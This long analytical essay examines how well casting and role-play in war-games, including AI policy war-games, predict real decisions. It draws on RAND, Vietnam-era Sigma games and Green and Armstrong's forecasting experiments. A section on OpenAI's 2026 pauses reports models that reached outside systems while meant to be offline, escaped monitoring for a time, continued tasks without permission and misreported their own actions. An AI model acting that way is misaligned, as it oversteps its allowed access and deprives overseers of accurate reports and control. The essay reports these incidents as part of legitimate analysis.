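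The rest of the series has drawn on a wide range of players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts, and they most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. If many of the experts came from public health, that preference may partly reflect their profession, though it is also a natural priority in a pandemic.

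RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers played members of the Principals Committee. In the games, China stirred up anger in the United States about AI and lost jobs, and its campaign then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible. A law student may struggle with that because the problem is hard, or because they have never seen how intelligence agencies present such evidence. The resulting recommendation, to attribute attacks faster, is sensible in either case.

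RAND has also summarised 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, which covered five more scenarios, including energy disputes in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The most revealing observation about players comes from an earlier scenario, which was run six times and is described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In it, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already crossed the threshold and asks for the government's support, so the players have to judge a technical claim as well as a political one.

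The players all received the same briefing, but their recommendations depended on what they already feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The cautious player and the investor in the invented example of the company head split in the same way, but here the split occurred among people playing a government.

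Real cabinets also contain people with different fears, so the split alone is not evidence of bad casting. It biases the result if the mix of views among the players differs from the mix in the government. A group with nine safety-minded players and three China hawks will tend to recommend something different from a group with the numbers reversed. The final recommendation therefore depends partly on who was invited, which readers can't see if the organiser reports only the recommendation.

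### Officials in Europe and executives at the Pentagon

Senior European officials played cabinet members in a similar game, held once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 officials per session (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the game, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Halfway through, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so pressuring the first company no longer solved the problem.

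These players were generally just one step below the people they played. A senior official may have briefed ministers for twenty years and know better than any outsider what a cabinet can do in a week. But the choice in the first half was political, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Officials might find that easier than their ministers would, because a minister would lose votes or a job over it and an official mostly would not. They might also find it harder, if they had helped to arrange the funding. The groups spent a good deal of time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis at all, and real officials may well do the same, since they would face that question before ministers did.

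The same six or seven issues dominated all three sessions with German, Dutch and French officials, including how to evaluate the model without relying on its developer's word. This suggests, though only weakly, that the issues don't arise from one country's habits, which sessions with officials from a single country couldn't have shown. The issues may still have come from the scenario, which was the same in all three sessions and was likely to raise some of them.

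The US national cybersecurity agency ran an exercise on AI with participants from government and industry in 2024. The Army has held two with company leaders, the first in 2025 and the second, which took half a day at the Pentagon, in April 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), leaders from the Army and the Department of War attended the second exercise with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

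The Army's exercise was about defending networks with AI agents, which was close to these executives' daily work, so they hardly had to imagine somebody else's job. That makes their judgement of what the technology can do unusually valuable. It also limits what can be learned from the exercise about AI companies, because a security executive knows how a company protects its systems, but the head of the company decides whether to release a model that might be dangerous. The Army also wanted to adopt AI agents faster, and several of the participating companies sell them. Their executives would probably favour adoption outside the game too, which makes them representative players, though their advice is hardly neutral.

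### One movement in every seat

At the opposite extreme from RAND's former principals, leaders of the animal movement filled every seat in the Sentient Futures game. The 19 players met in Warsaw for four rounds over three hours, playing governments, leading AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders, the media and animal advocates. Roles were assigned by expertise, so the people playing meat producers presumably knew the industry, but they were still advocates, without a producer's shareholders to satisfy.

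The scenario began in January 2029, when China was promoting an AI system for raising caged chickens, both domestically and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells). Advocates campaigned against the Chinese system in Africa but had little effect on consumers, who cared about price. Vegan employees of a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until AGI arrived and made the strikers replaceable. The government then ordered the company to fire them. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president. By the last round, almost nobody in power was thinking about chickens, and the United States and China were preparing for war.

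The players cared a great deal about animals, but the future they produced was not the one they hoped for. That deserves some weight, because wishful thinking is unlikely to explain such an outcome. There were still traces of hope in the game. Sympathetic employees of AI companies became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, the kind of event that charity leaders are well placed to imagine.

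Pessimism can be a shared belief too, however. One player was struck that two versions of the game both ended with the United States and China heading for war and animals forgotten. The organisers saw all their runs converge towards conflict between the great powers. But they had adapted the game from the *AI 2027* exercise, which features a race between the two countries, and had written an opening in which the rivalry was already under way. People who had read similar things then played both superpowers. Among other changes, the organisers would next time force players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

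The people who played the animal organisations were, in effect, playing their own jobs. One of them felt "woefully underprepared" in the role, because probably none of them had worked out a strategy in advance. These players resembled the people they represented about as closely as players can, so the remark is also evidence about the real organisations. If the movement's leaders arrive at a game without a plan for rapid progress in AI, their organisations probably have no such plan either. The American president's moves in the same game support no similar inference, because the player knew the president only from the outside.

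### From a cast list to a claim about the world

A good record of a game can support quite strong claims about the people who took part. For example, records show that officials in three European countries disagreed over when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a crisis, and that the players most afraid of China in RAND's game wanted to speed up American AI.

Even a very detailed record cannot show whether the real decision-makers would have made the same choice. Suppose Smith and colleagues found in their notes that the eleven people with government experience in run 4 had recommended the same response as the mostly junior analysts in run 3. That would suggest government experience makes little difference to this choice. But both groups might still have chosen differently from the real committee, since every player had accepted an invitation to spend two hours on AI. To find out, a researcher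 would have to compare the players' choices with decisions that real governments and companies made.

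## War-games compared with what later happened

The most direct test of a war-game is to compare it with what the real decision-makers later do. But the real situation hardly ever matches the one the designers wrote. If the real company head has a weaker AI model than the one in the game, a different rival or a law that the designers did not foresee, then a different choice is poor evidence that the player was unrealistic. The game may also change what people do. If an official plays through a disaster and then works to prevent it, the game will look inaccurate.

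Even when the circumstances match, there is only one real decision to compare with the game. Suppose players from one pool would delay a risky release 60% of the time and players from another pool 20% of the time. One of the pools matches the real company head, but nobody knows which. If the company head delays, the odds in favour of the first pool triple (0.6 divided by 0.2), so someone who started at 50% should now be 75% confident in it. The odds should change less the more the real decision differs from the one in the game.

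### OpenAI's pauses

The most advanced technology in Intelligence Rising is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the chance to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many players knew about AI risk and had talked about safety while playing the companies, so one might have expected them to be more cautious than a real company head.

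In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly delayed model development. In July one of its unreleased models reached outside systems during an internal hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and it slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

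On 20 September, a research model that should have been offline exploited a flaw and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models until 1 October. On 28 September it shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it did so because the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes misreported what it had done.

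So a real company accepted the kind of delays that no team would accept at the end of the game. This is weaker evidence that the players were unrealistic than it first appears, because the decisions were so different. A company that shelves one model can release the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but a team that held back radically transformative AI might have lost the game.

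The length of the game's turns also matters. US elections, which are four years apart, come every two turns, so each turn represents two years. Both of OpenAI's training pauses and the gap between the shelved model and its successor would easily fit inside one turn. If a team that held back had to wait a full turn, it faced a two-year delay, and on the last turn it had no later chance to deploy. Cautious players might well have accepted a three-month delay. Facilitators could test this by offering delays of different lengths.

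No one played OpenAI either. Its written policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal safety group that may review decisions and a board committee that oversees them. Two or three people playing a company for an afternoon have no such policy or committee, so they may find it easier to go ahead even if they care as much about safety as OpenAI's staff do.

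Other events in 2026 look more like the game. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra and, on 3 September, announced that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed, though it is easier to agree publicly than to stop. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff and that rivals might be hard to persuade. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training may cost a company less when paying customers are waiting for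 the same chips, though OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays".

Some teams in Intelligence Rising did pause development before they reached the final technology, which often averted a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". OpenAI's pauses are much more like the teams' early pauses than like a refusal to deploy at the end of the game. They are therefore a reason to doubt that early caution is less realistic, but only a slight reason to think the players were too reckless in the final turn. The game itself may have made somebody more cautious, since AI companies arranged four of the sessions, but nothing links those sessions to OpenAI's decisions.

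### Slow governments and neglected safety

In Intelligence Rising, some of the slow-moving government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or nearing the final technology. Events in Washington in 2026 fit this fairly well. OpenAI discovered its incidents itself and decided when to pause training and when to resume. It had already paused twice by 29 September, when President Trump was due to meet AI executives (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

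California and the European Union had rules in place before the July incident, though these may turn out to be too weak. The Californian law on frontier AI, in force since January, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its safety practices line up with that law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

No players could have produced this result, however well they represented their governments, because the only state teams were the United States and China. The designers had tried additional teams in the early free-form games and found that a team had little effect if it neither developed advanced AI nor had the authority to govern it directly. That was a reasonable basis for leaving out most countries, but California and the EU do have some authority over AI companies.

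The companies in the games tended to stress safety to governments and neglect it internally. Those racing for the final technology often ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In one typical move, Microsoft signed a treaty limiting its research and then continued the research in secret. OpenAI's August announcement partly supports this portrayal. The company said alignment had long been at the core of its research but admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. However, it disclosed the gap itself and then added monitoring to close it, which it estimates raises the computing cost of the covered runs by roughly 20%.

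This result is hard to check. A game's facilitator sees every secret action, but outsiders learn that a company has neglected safety only if somebody discloses it or something goes wrong. Neglect is therefore much easier to confirm than to rule out. A company that published nothing about its monitoring in 2026 might have been more careful than OpenAI or far less careful.

### What the designers missed and what they got right

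Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their game missed several later developments. Players represented big firms, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, but small start-ups went on to develop much of the most innovative AI. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They did not foresee how important Altman would become, or his attempts to raise trillions of dollars. They also found it hard to represent companies that give their models away, such as Mistral and Meta. They expected AI products to become hugely popular but did not anticipate ChatGPT in particular.

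Most of these omissions concern which roles were included. A former technology executive could have played Alphabet entirely convincingly and still had no opportunity to act as Altman did.

The speed of AI progress was the part of the designers' work that best matched later events. In 2019 they made AI advance faster in the game than they thought likely, partly to make players consider that possibility and partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. This pace proved more accurate than their real expectations. The designers set the pace, so the players deserve no credit for its accuracy, and the designers claim little themselves.

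### The bombing of North Vietnam

The Sigma games, a much older series, can be tested unusually well against later events. American officials played these classified games about Vietnam from 1962 to 1967. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the April 1964 game had three teams of about 15 players each, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Umpires decided the results without using fixed tables. The main question was whether the United States could save South Vietnam by bombing the North.

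Ford, a CIA officer who was present at the game, describes it in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The players were working-level officials, with military ranks from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, and the American team included some firm believers in air power. The American team bombed the North heavily, but the North kept up its pressure on the South. The Americans then had to choose between a larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage their prestige. In September senior officials played another version, and the outcome was similarly depressing. In the real war, sustained American bombing began in early 1965, and the North persisted.

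The forecast was easy to check because the government ignored the warning. If President Johnson had called off the bombing, nobody would have known whether the forecast was right.

The American team represented Washington well because it made the same mistake of expecting too much from bombing. Ford remarks that the real use of air power somewhat resembled the team's plan. Two CIA officers who took part complained to their director about "facile assumptions" that attacks on the North would make it call off the war. They also thought the players had seriously underestimated the effect of public opinion in the United States. Players who shared the real leaders' misconceptions were useful here, as long as other people decided the effects of the bombing.

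Those other people make it harder to say why the game was right. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, accused the organisers of rigging it. The game had no fixed rules, so the accusation was hard to prove or disprove. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, quote the game director's view in 1964 that the North could probably absorb any punishment that air and commando raids from the South could then deliver. If the umpires already believed this, their rulings would have reproduced it. The belief was correct, but the game would then have communicated it without providing independent evidence for it.

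Experts had reached much the same conclusion without playing a war-game. In March 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department led a small group of intelligence officers who spent about two weeks studying whether bombing would work. They argued in their report that the North cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about protecting its factories, and would escalate if the United States did. Intelligence officers also sat on several of the teams in the April game, so the game may have been accurate because of what they knew.

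Schneider and Ganz find the same warning throughout the series, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. The April and September games suggest that the players' seniority made little difference to the outcome. But the comparison was not controlled, because the September game was a repeat, played after five months of worsening news.

The problem was mostly how officials used the result. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that it got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to the president. McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also dismissed them. But the games led the CIA's director and George Ball, an under-secretary of state, to lose confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering it when a recent war-game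 had shown that it would not work.

Ford's explanation is kinder to the leaders. South Vietnam was collapsing, they had to do something, and they cared more about America's position in the world than about Vietnam. A leader with those priorities could believe the game's results and bomb anyway. Having senior officials play did not solve this problem, since Bundy and LeMay took part in the series and still rejected its findings.

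### Errors in declassified games

People remember the Sigma games partly because they were right. Curry examined less flattering cases by comparing the rules of declassified professional games with what later happened. Besides the tank rules that disagreed so widely, he looked at the US Naval War College's games before the Second World War. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said afterwards that nothing in the war with Japan had surprised the navy except the kamikaze attacks. Curry found a less impressive record in the college's 1936 rules and scenarios:

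| What the 1936 games assumed | What happened in the Pacific |
|---|---|
| A decisive battle between the main fleets | Many smaller actions, dominated by air power |
| Gunnery mostly by day | Gunnery mostly by night |
| A minor role for aircraft | A major role for aircraft |
| No convoys | Important convoys |

The rules also omitted Japan's Long Lance torpedo, which had a range of about 20 kilometres. Curry blames the navy's intelligence for this, because the rule writers did not know the weapon existed. He also warns against judging the games by their rules alone, because designers sometimes chose unlikely scenarios to make officers improvise.

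In his most striking example, Curry noticed while playing a hobby game about a Soviet invasion of Western Europe that the attackers could not keep their forces supplied. Before 1973 a Soviet tank division had only 250 supply vehicles, compared with about 1,500 later. He calculates that the invasion would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had resisted. The professional games he could check did not account for this, although many records remain classified. In those games, even a player who knew exactly how a Soviet general thought would have commanded an army that could not have kept moving in reality.

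Good rules can make up for inexpert players, at least on technical questions. During the Second World War, writers including Isaac Asimov played Fletcher Pratt's naval game in a New York ballroom, sometimes alongside serving officers. Professionals thought that a German pocket battleship might sink the three British cruisers sent against it at the River Plate in 1939. In Pratt's game the cruisers fought it to a standstill, as they did in reality. But this result concerns guns and armour, and gives no reason to think that novelists would decide whether to start a war in the way admirals do.

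Such verdicts can also change. A 2003 commercial board game assumed that Russia might send 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would immediately send as many. In 2020, Curry called its assumptions about scale completely wrong, because the war that began in 2014 had mostly involved small units. In February 2022, Russia invaded with a force about as large as the game had assumed, though NATO did not send an army to meet it.

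Curry's examples cannot show how often professional games go wrong, because he picked them to show that errors occur. They are also much more informative about rules than about players. Rulebooks survive in archives, and anyone can check them against a later war, but they don't record who played or what a different group would have done.

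## Experiments on whether role-players need to be experts

Archives rarely show what different players would have done, but researchers can test this by giving the same conflict to many groups. Kesten Green and the forecasting specialist J. Scott Armstrong did so with real conflicts, most of which were already over. Some participants acted out a conflict, while others only predicted how it would end. The role-players, most of them students, were right about twice as often as experts who only made predictions. This is good evidence for acting conflicts out, but much weaker evidence that anyone can play, because hardly any experts took part as players.

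### How the experiments worked

One of the eight test cases in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) was Alltel's attempt to take over CenturyTel, a smaller American phone company. In 2001 CenturyTel offered to sell its mobile business to Alltel. Alltel declined, and shortly afterwards bid for the whole company at 40% above its share price. CenturyTel's board resisted, so Alltel appealed directly to outside shareholders. Green based his description of the dispute largely on press reports from before it ended, and renamed the companies Localville and Expander so that participants would not recognise them.

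Participants chose from a list of possible endings, which Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reproduce:

- Expander's bid failed completely.
- Expander bought only Localville's mobile business.
- The takeover succeeded at or close to the offer of $43 a share.
- The takeover succeeded at a price well above the offer.

Alltel eventually bought only the mobile business. Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. None of the seven game theorists (specialists in the mathematics of strategic decisions) chose the right answer, but four of the ten groups of students who acted out the conflict did.

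In what Green calls simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and the researcher takes their outcome as the forecast. Unaided judgement means thinking about the conflict without acting it out or using another formal method.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes the sessions in more detail. One test case was a strike by nurses, who were angry that management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each group had two players for the union, two for management and one mediator. The players read their own roles before reading a description of the dispute. They put on badges with their characters' names, introduced themselves in character and arranged to meet. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Afterwards, each player recorded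 which option matched the group's decision or, if time had run out, what the group would probably have decided.

These sessions were much simpler than an AI war-game. They covered one decision instead of years of events, and the players' decision was the result, so no facilitator had to rule on what happened next. That makes them a cleaner test of players, but a good score doesn't show how well a group would do over six decisions in a row, with a facilitator's rulings in between.

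### Students who acted and experts who predicted

The table combines Green's 2005 results with Green and Armstrong's for experts. It shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Chance | Students predicting | Experts predicting | Game theorists predicting | Students role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
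| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Alltel bids for CenturyTel | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
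| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |
| Number of forecasts | | 354 | 106 | 101 | 105 |

The role-players did better than every other group in all eight conflicts. If they and the game theorists had been equally good, the role-players would have done better in all eight only about once in 256 tries. The result surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, mediators and others how accurate they expected each group to be. The typical guess was 50% for game theorists, 45% for other experts and 40% for students acting the conflict out.

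The experts included specialists in conflict, in forecasting and in the relevant field, such as industrial relations for the pay disputes. In a direct comparison using a smaller set of student forecasts, the experts were right 32% of the time and the students 29%. Experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, and those with more experience 29%. According to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a summary by the professional society INFORMS, the researchers also gauged confidence by asking experts how likely they would have been to change their answers with more time. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and the 35 low-confidence ones 41%. With so few forecasts, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they are not a reason to prefer less experienced or less confident experts. But neither long experience nor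 confidence helped to identify the more accurate experts.

A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time on average. Forecasts were much better when Green took the most common result from all the groups that played a conflict, which was right in seven of the eight cases. It was right even for the phone companies, where only four groups in ten reached the real outcome. In the one exception, the artists' protest, the most common result still resembled what the Dutch government did. An organiser who runs an AI war-game only once doesn't get this gain in accuracy.

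Using the most common result as the forecast also makes casting bias less harmful. Suppose the real parties would strike a deal 80% of the time and student players 55% of the time. That is a large bias, but a deal is the most likely outcome in both cases, so enough student sessions would still give the right forecast. The bias would matter if an organiser wanted to know the probability of a breakdown, because students would fail to reach a deal 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the real parties.

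The average of 62% may also be closer to the best achievable score than it looks. If the real parties would have settled a dispute one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, players with exactly the same tendencies would match what actually happened in only 58% of sessions on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Nobody knows how close the eight real decisions were, or therefore how much better expert players could have done.

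### Why acting it out helped

The role-players may have succeeded because they had more information about the parties' roles than some of the people who made predictions. To test this, Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, gave the full role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the artists' protest or the supermarket plan from the decision-makers' point of view. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles.

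*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reported a larger test of the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Twenty-seven naval postgraduates, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, and 103 second-year students thought about how each party would see a conflict and then predicted the decision. Over nine conflicts, the naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. Novices who acted out the same conflicts in groups were right 60% of the time.

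Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict involves a series of moves and replies. A forecaster has to guess one side's offer, the other side's reaction, the response to that reaction, and so on, with more uncertainty at each step. Role-players don't have to foresee the replies, because the players on the other side make them.

Talking to one's own side matters too. In another of Armstrong's experiments, participants played the board of the drug company Upjohn after medical scientists had unanimously recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. Nobody represented the regulators or the patients. Of 83 groups in 12 countries, none withdrew the drug, and 76% kept selling it while fighting any ban, as the real company did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, without a role, only 2% chose that option.

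Other researchers gave the case to 44 people and asked each to imagine being a board member who had to send in a vote because they could not attend the meeting. In this group, 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When participants in the same research met as boards, no board withdrew it. Armstrong had invented some details to make the case more extreme, so the results are weak evidence of how often real boards behave this badly. But they do suggest that a person playing a company alone may be more willing to give up a dangerous product than the same person would be in a boardroom. AI war-games that give a whole company to one player could therefore make companies look too cautious, even if that player knows the industry well.

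Panalba was also the only case in which game theorists, with 84% of their forecasts correct, did slightly better than role-players. Green left it out of his later comparison because the parties to the conflict never interacted.

### What the advice on casting rests on

Armstrong advises that role-players should be "somewhat similar to the people they represent". He thinks similar backgrounds, attitudes and objectives ought to matter, but says the little evidence available suggests that casting is not critical. Organisers should therefore use closely matched players if they are cheap to recruit, and otherwise accept a rough match.

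Armstrong cites three pieces of evidence. The first is Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners so intensely that Zimbardo ended it early. This shows that students can become absorbed in a role, but not that they behave as real guards do. The second is a review by Ashton and Krammer, who found considerable similarities between how students and other people make decisions. The third comes from political games, which are much closer to AI war-games, and from it he concluded that experts and novices produced similar results.

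Mandel (1977) concluded cautiously in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* that professional players "may not always be needed". He studied professional games at RAND and MIT, two CIA games he had directed, and a series of student games at Yale. The Yale games repeated a CIA game about islands that China and Vietnam both claimed, and someone who had played in the CIA game briefed the students. Expert and non-expert players at Yale got similar results, but both groups were students. The Yale results also resembled those from RAND and MIT, although those games were about different crises, such as a Soviet invasion of China.

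Mandel measured how the teams made decisions and how they saw other countries, but did not check whether their decisions matched those of real governments. His findings are therefore more reassuring for people who use games to study group discussion than for those who want a forecast.

Green gave experienced people and students the same roles, but only on a very small scale. For the nurses' strike, he recruited ten people with relevant experience as union negotiators, managers, management negotiators or mediators, and divided them into two groups. He stopped both after an hour and a half, before either had reached an agreement. When he asked what would have happened if they had continued, both groups named the real outcome, as did 16 of the 20 student groups.

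A kind of group that was right only half the time would still get two out of two right a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 80%, a researcher would need about 80 groups of each kind. The nurses' strike alone would require 400 experienced negotiators.

Most of the student groups finished bargaining within an hour, while the experienced groups were still negotiating after ninety minutes. With only two experienced groups, this difference may mean nothing, or experienced negotiators may be slower to concede. If they are slower, a game with students could predict the terms of a settlement correctly but underestimate how long the dispute would last. That would matter in an AI war-game where one company gains six weeks on another while they negotiate.

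Green also tried assigning roles by aptitude. In his steel case, based on a real decision at British Steel, groups of ten students played the managers. In eight groups, he asked for "natural leaders" to volunteer as chairman, and for people good at quantitative analysis to volunteer as finance director or chief planner. Five of these eight groups reached the same decision as the real managers, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. This comparison is also far too small to detect a moderate benefit, and the volunteers still had no experience of running a steel company.

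The experiments provide plenty of evidence about students who predict, experts who predict and students who act, but almost none about experts who act. Expertise added little to prediction, but it may add more to role-play. Experts may predict badly because they cannot work out a long series of moves and replies in their heads, and acting would remove that obstacle. INFORMS reports a similar change with another method, in which Green and Armstrong asked experts to recall and analyse similar past conflicts. Those who could think of at least two made 39% fewer errors.

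One anecdote about expert role-players comes from Contact Energy, a private company in New Zealand. After the government decided to break up its state electricity generator, Contact wanted to know how the new competitors would behave, so its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They ignored the results because their behaviour in the game was so different from what they believed about the market. A general manager later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it. The executives knew the industry well, yet their role-playing predicted the market better than their own beliefs did. Nobody ran the same simulation with students, so it is impossible to tell whether the executives' knowledge helped.

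Armstrong had a similar experience as one of two editors negotiating with a publisher over royalties from their journal. He was confident that the two sides would agree, but they didn't, and both lost as a result. When he later gave a disguised version of the case to others, 42% of role-playing sessions ended without an agreement, while only 12% of the people who made predictions expected that.

### What to tell the players and how often to play

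An organiser can tell players to act as they themselves would in the role, or as they think the real person would. Armstrong cited a 1984 study by Kipper and Har-Even in which this choice substantially changed the outcome. He did not know which instruction gave better forecasts, and recommended running some sessions with each. If the results differ, the organiser should have less confidence in them.

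The kind of player an organiser needs depends on whether players are told to act as themselves in the job or to imitate a real person. In the earlier example, a company head's alignment team wants three more months. Someone who has worried about AI risk for years will probably wait if told to act as they would in that job. If told to act as the head of a particular company would, the same person may release the model, because they believe the real head would. Players acting as themselves should therefore have goals similar to the decision-maker's, while players imitating a real person need to know that person. A colleague who has watched the company head make twenty such decisions has a clear advantage over a student in imitating them. The student role-players in Green's experiments had only a short written description to go on, so the experiments could not have shown how much such knowledge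 helps.

Even the order in which players read their instructions can affect the outcome. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, 47 pairs learned their roles before reading about a legal case and 47 learned them afterwards, and the two groups reached different results. People who already know their side read the facts with that side in mind. Real decision-makers always know their side, so Armstrong recommends giving players their roles first.

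He also suggests running about ten sessions, five with one description of the conflict and five with another, and adding more if the results differ greatly. This helps check whether the results depend on how the conflict is worded, but five sessions per description are only enough to reveal a large effect. If players would strike in 60% of sessions whichever description they read, the number of sessions with a strike would still differ by two or more between the two sets about a third of the time.

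Ten sessions is already more than most AI war-games run with a single scenario. Armstrong thinks organisers should spend less on realism so they can afford ten, because a study comparing elaborate and simple doctor-patient role-plays found few differences. By the same reasoning, an organiser would choose ten groups of students over two groups of former officials. That is sensible unless the students' casting bias is much larger.

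### Which conflicts the results cover

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong chose them. They may have picked conflicts with surprising endings, which would be hard for anyone to predict. To check, Green compared the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest to predict with the four they found hardest. Role-play reduced the error by 49% in the easy ones and 45% in the hard ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain its advantage. The check cannot rule out that the researchers preferred disputes that students could easily act out. Most students can understand why a nurse wants higher pay or a shareholder wants a better price, and a page of description gives them most of what else they need to play the role.

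Other researchers suggested in 2002 that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns did not weaken the case for role-playing. He then added the takeover, the water dispute and the pay-grade dispute, which resembled conflicts that game theorists had chosen to study. The game theorists' average score rose to 39% on these three, but the role-players scored 63%. These scores may still understate what game theory can do, because the game theorists were unpaid volunteers and apparently did not build formal models.

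Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, answers more of the reviewers' objections, though he was not a neutral party because much of the data was his own. He concedes that the researchers who ran the experiments expected a particular result, which might have influenced the participants. He would like someone who believes in game theory to repeat the experiments. He also admits that little is known about how best to run a role-play or when it works better than other methods.

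Hindsight is another possible problem. Six of the eight conflicts had lists of possible decisions written after the real decision was known. A list that contains the right answer makes forecasting easier for everyone, and players in an AI war-game usually have no list. The football dispute is more convincing because Armstrong's team wrote the description before negotiations began. Six of the ten sessions ended in a strike, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published his forecast of a strike in July 1982, well before the football players walked out. At the time, an insurance company was selling strike cover on the assumption that a strike was much less likely.

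Most of the conflicts had two sides, even when several people represented each. Armstrong expects role-play to work best in such cases, because a real situation in which many parties hold different views is hard to match. His evidence is a series of mock party conventions at Washington and Lee University. Since 1908, participants there had played state delegations, interest groups and politicians to choose a presidential candidate for the party out of office, usually two or three months before the real convention. By 1984 they had picked the eventual nominee 13 times out of 18. Opinion polls were available for the last 12 of these contests, and the polls and the mock convention each picked the nominee eight times.

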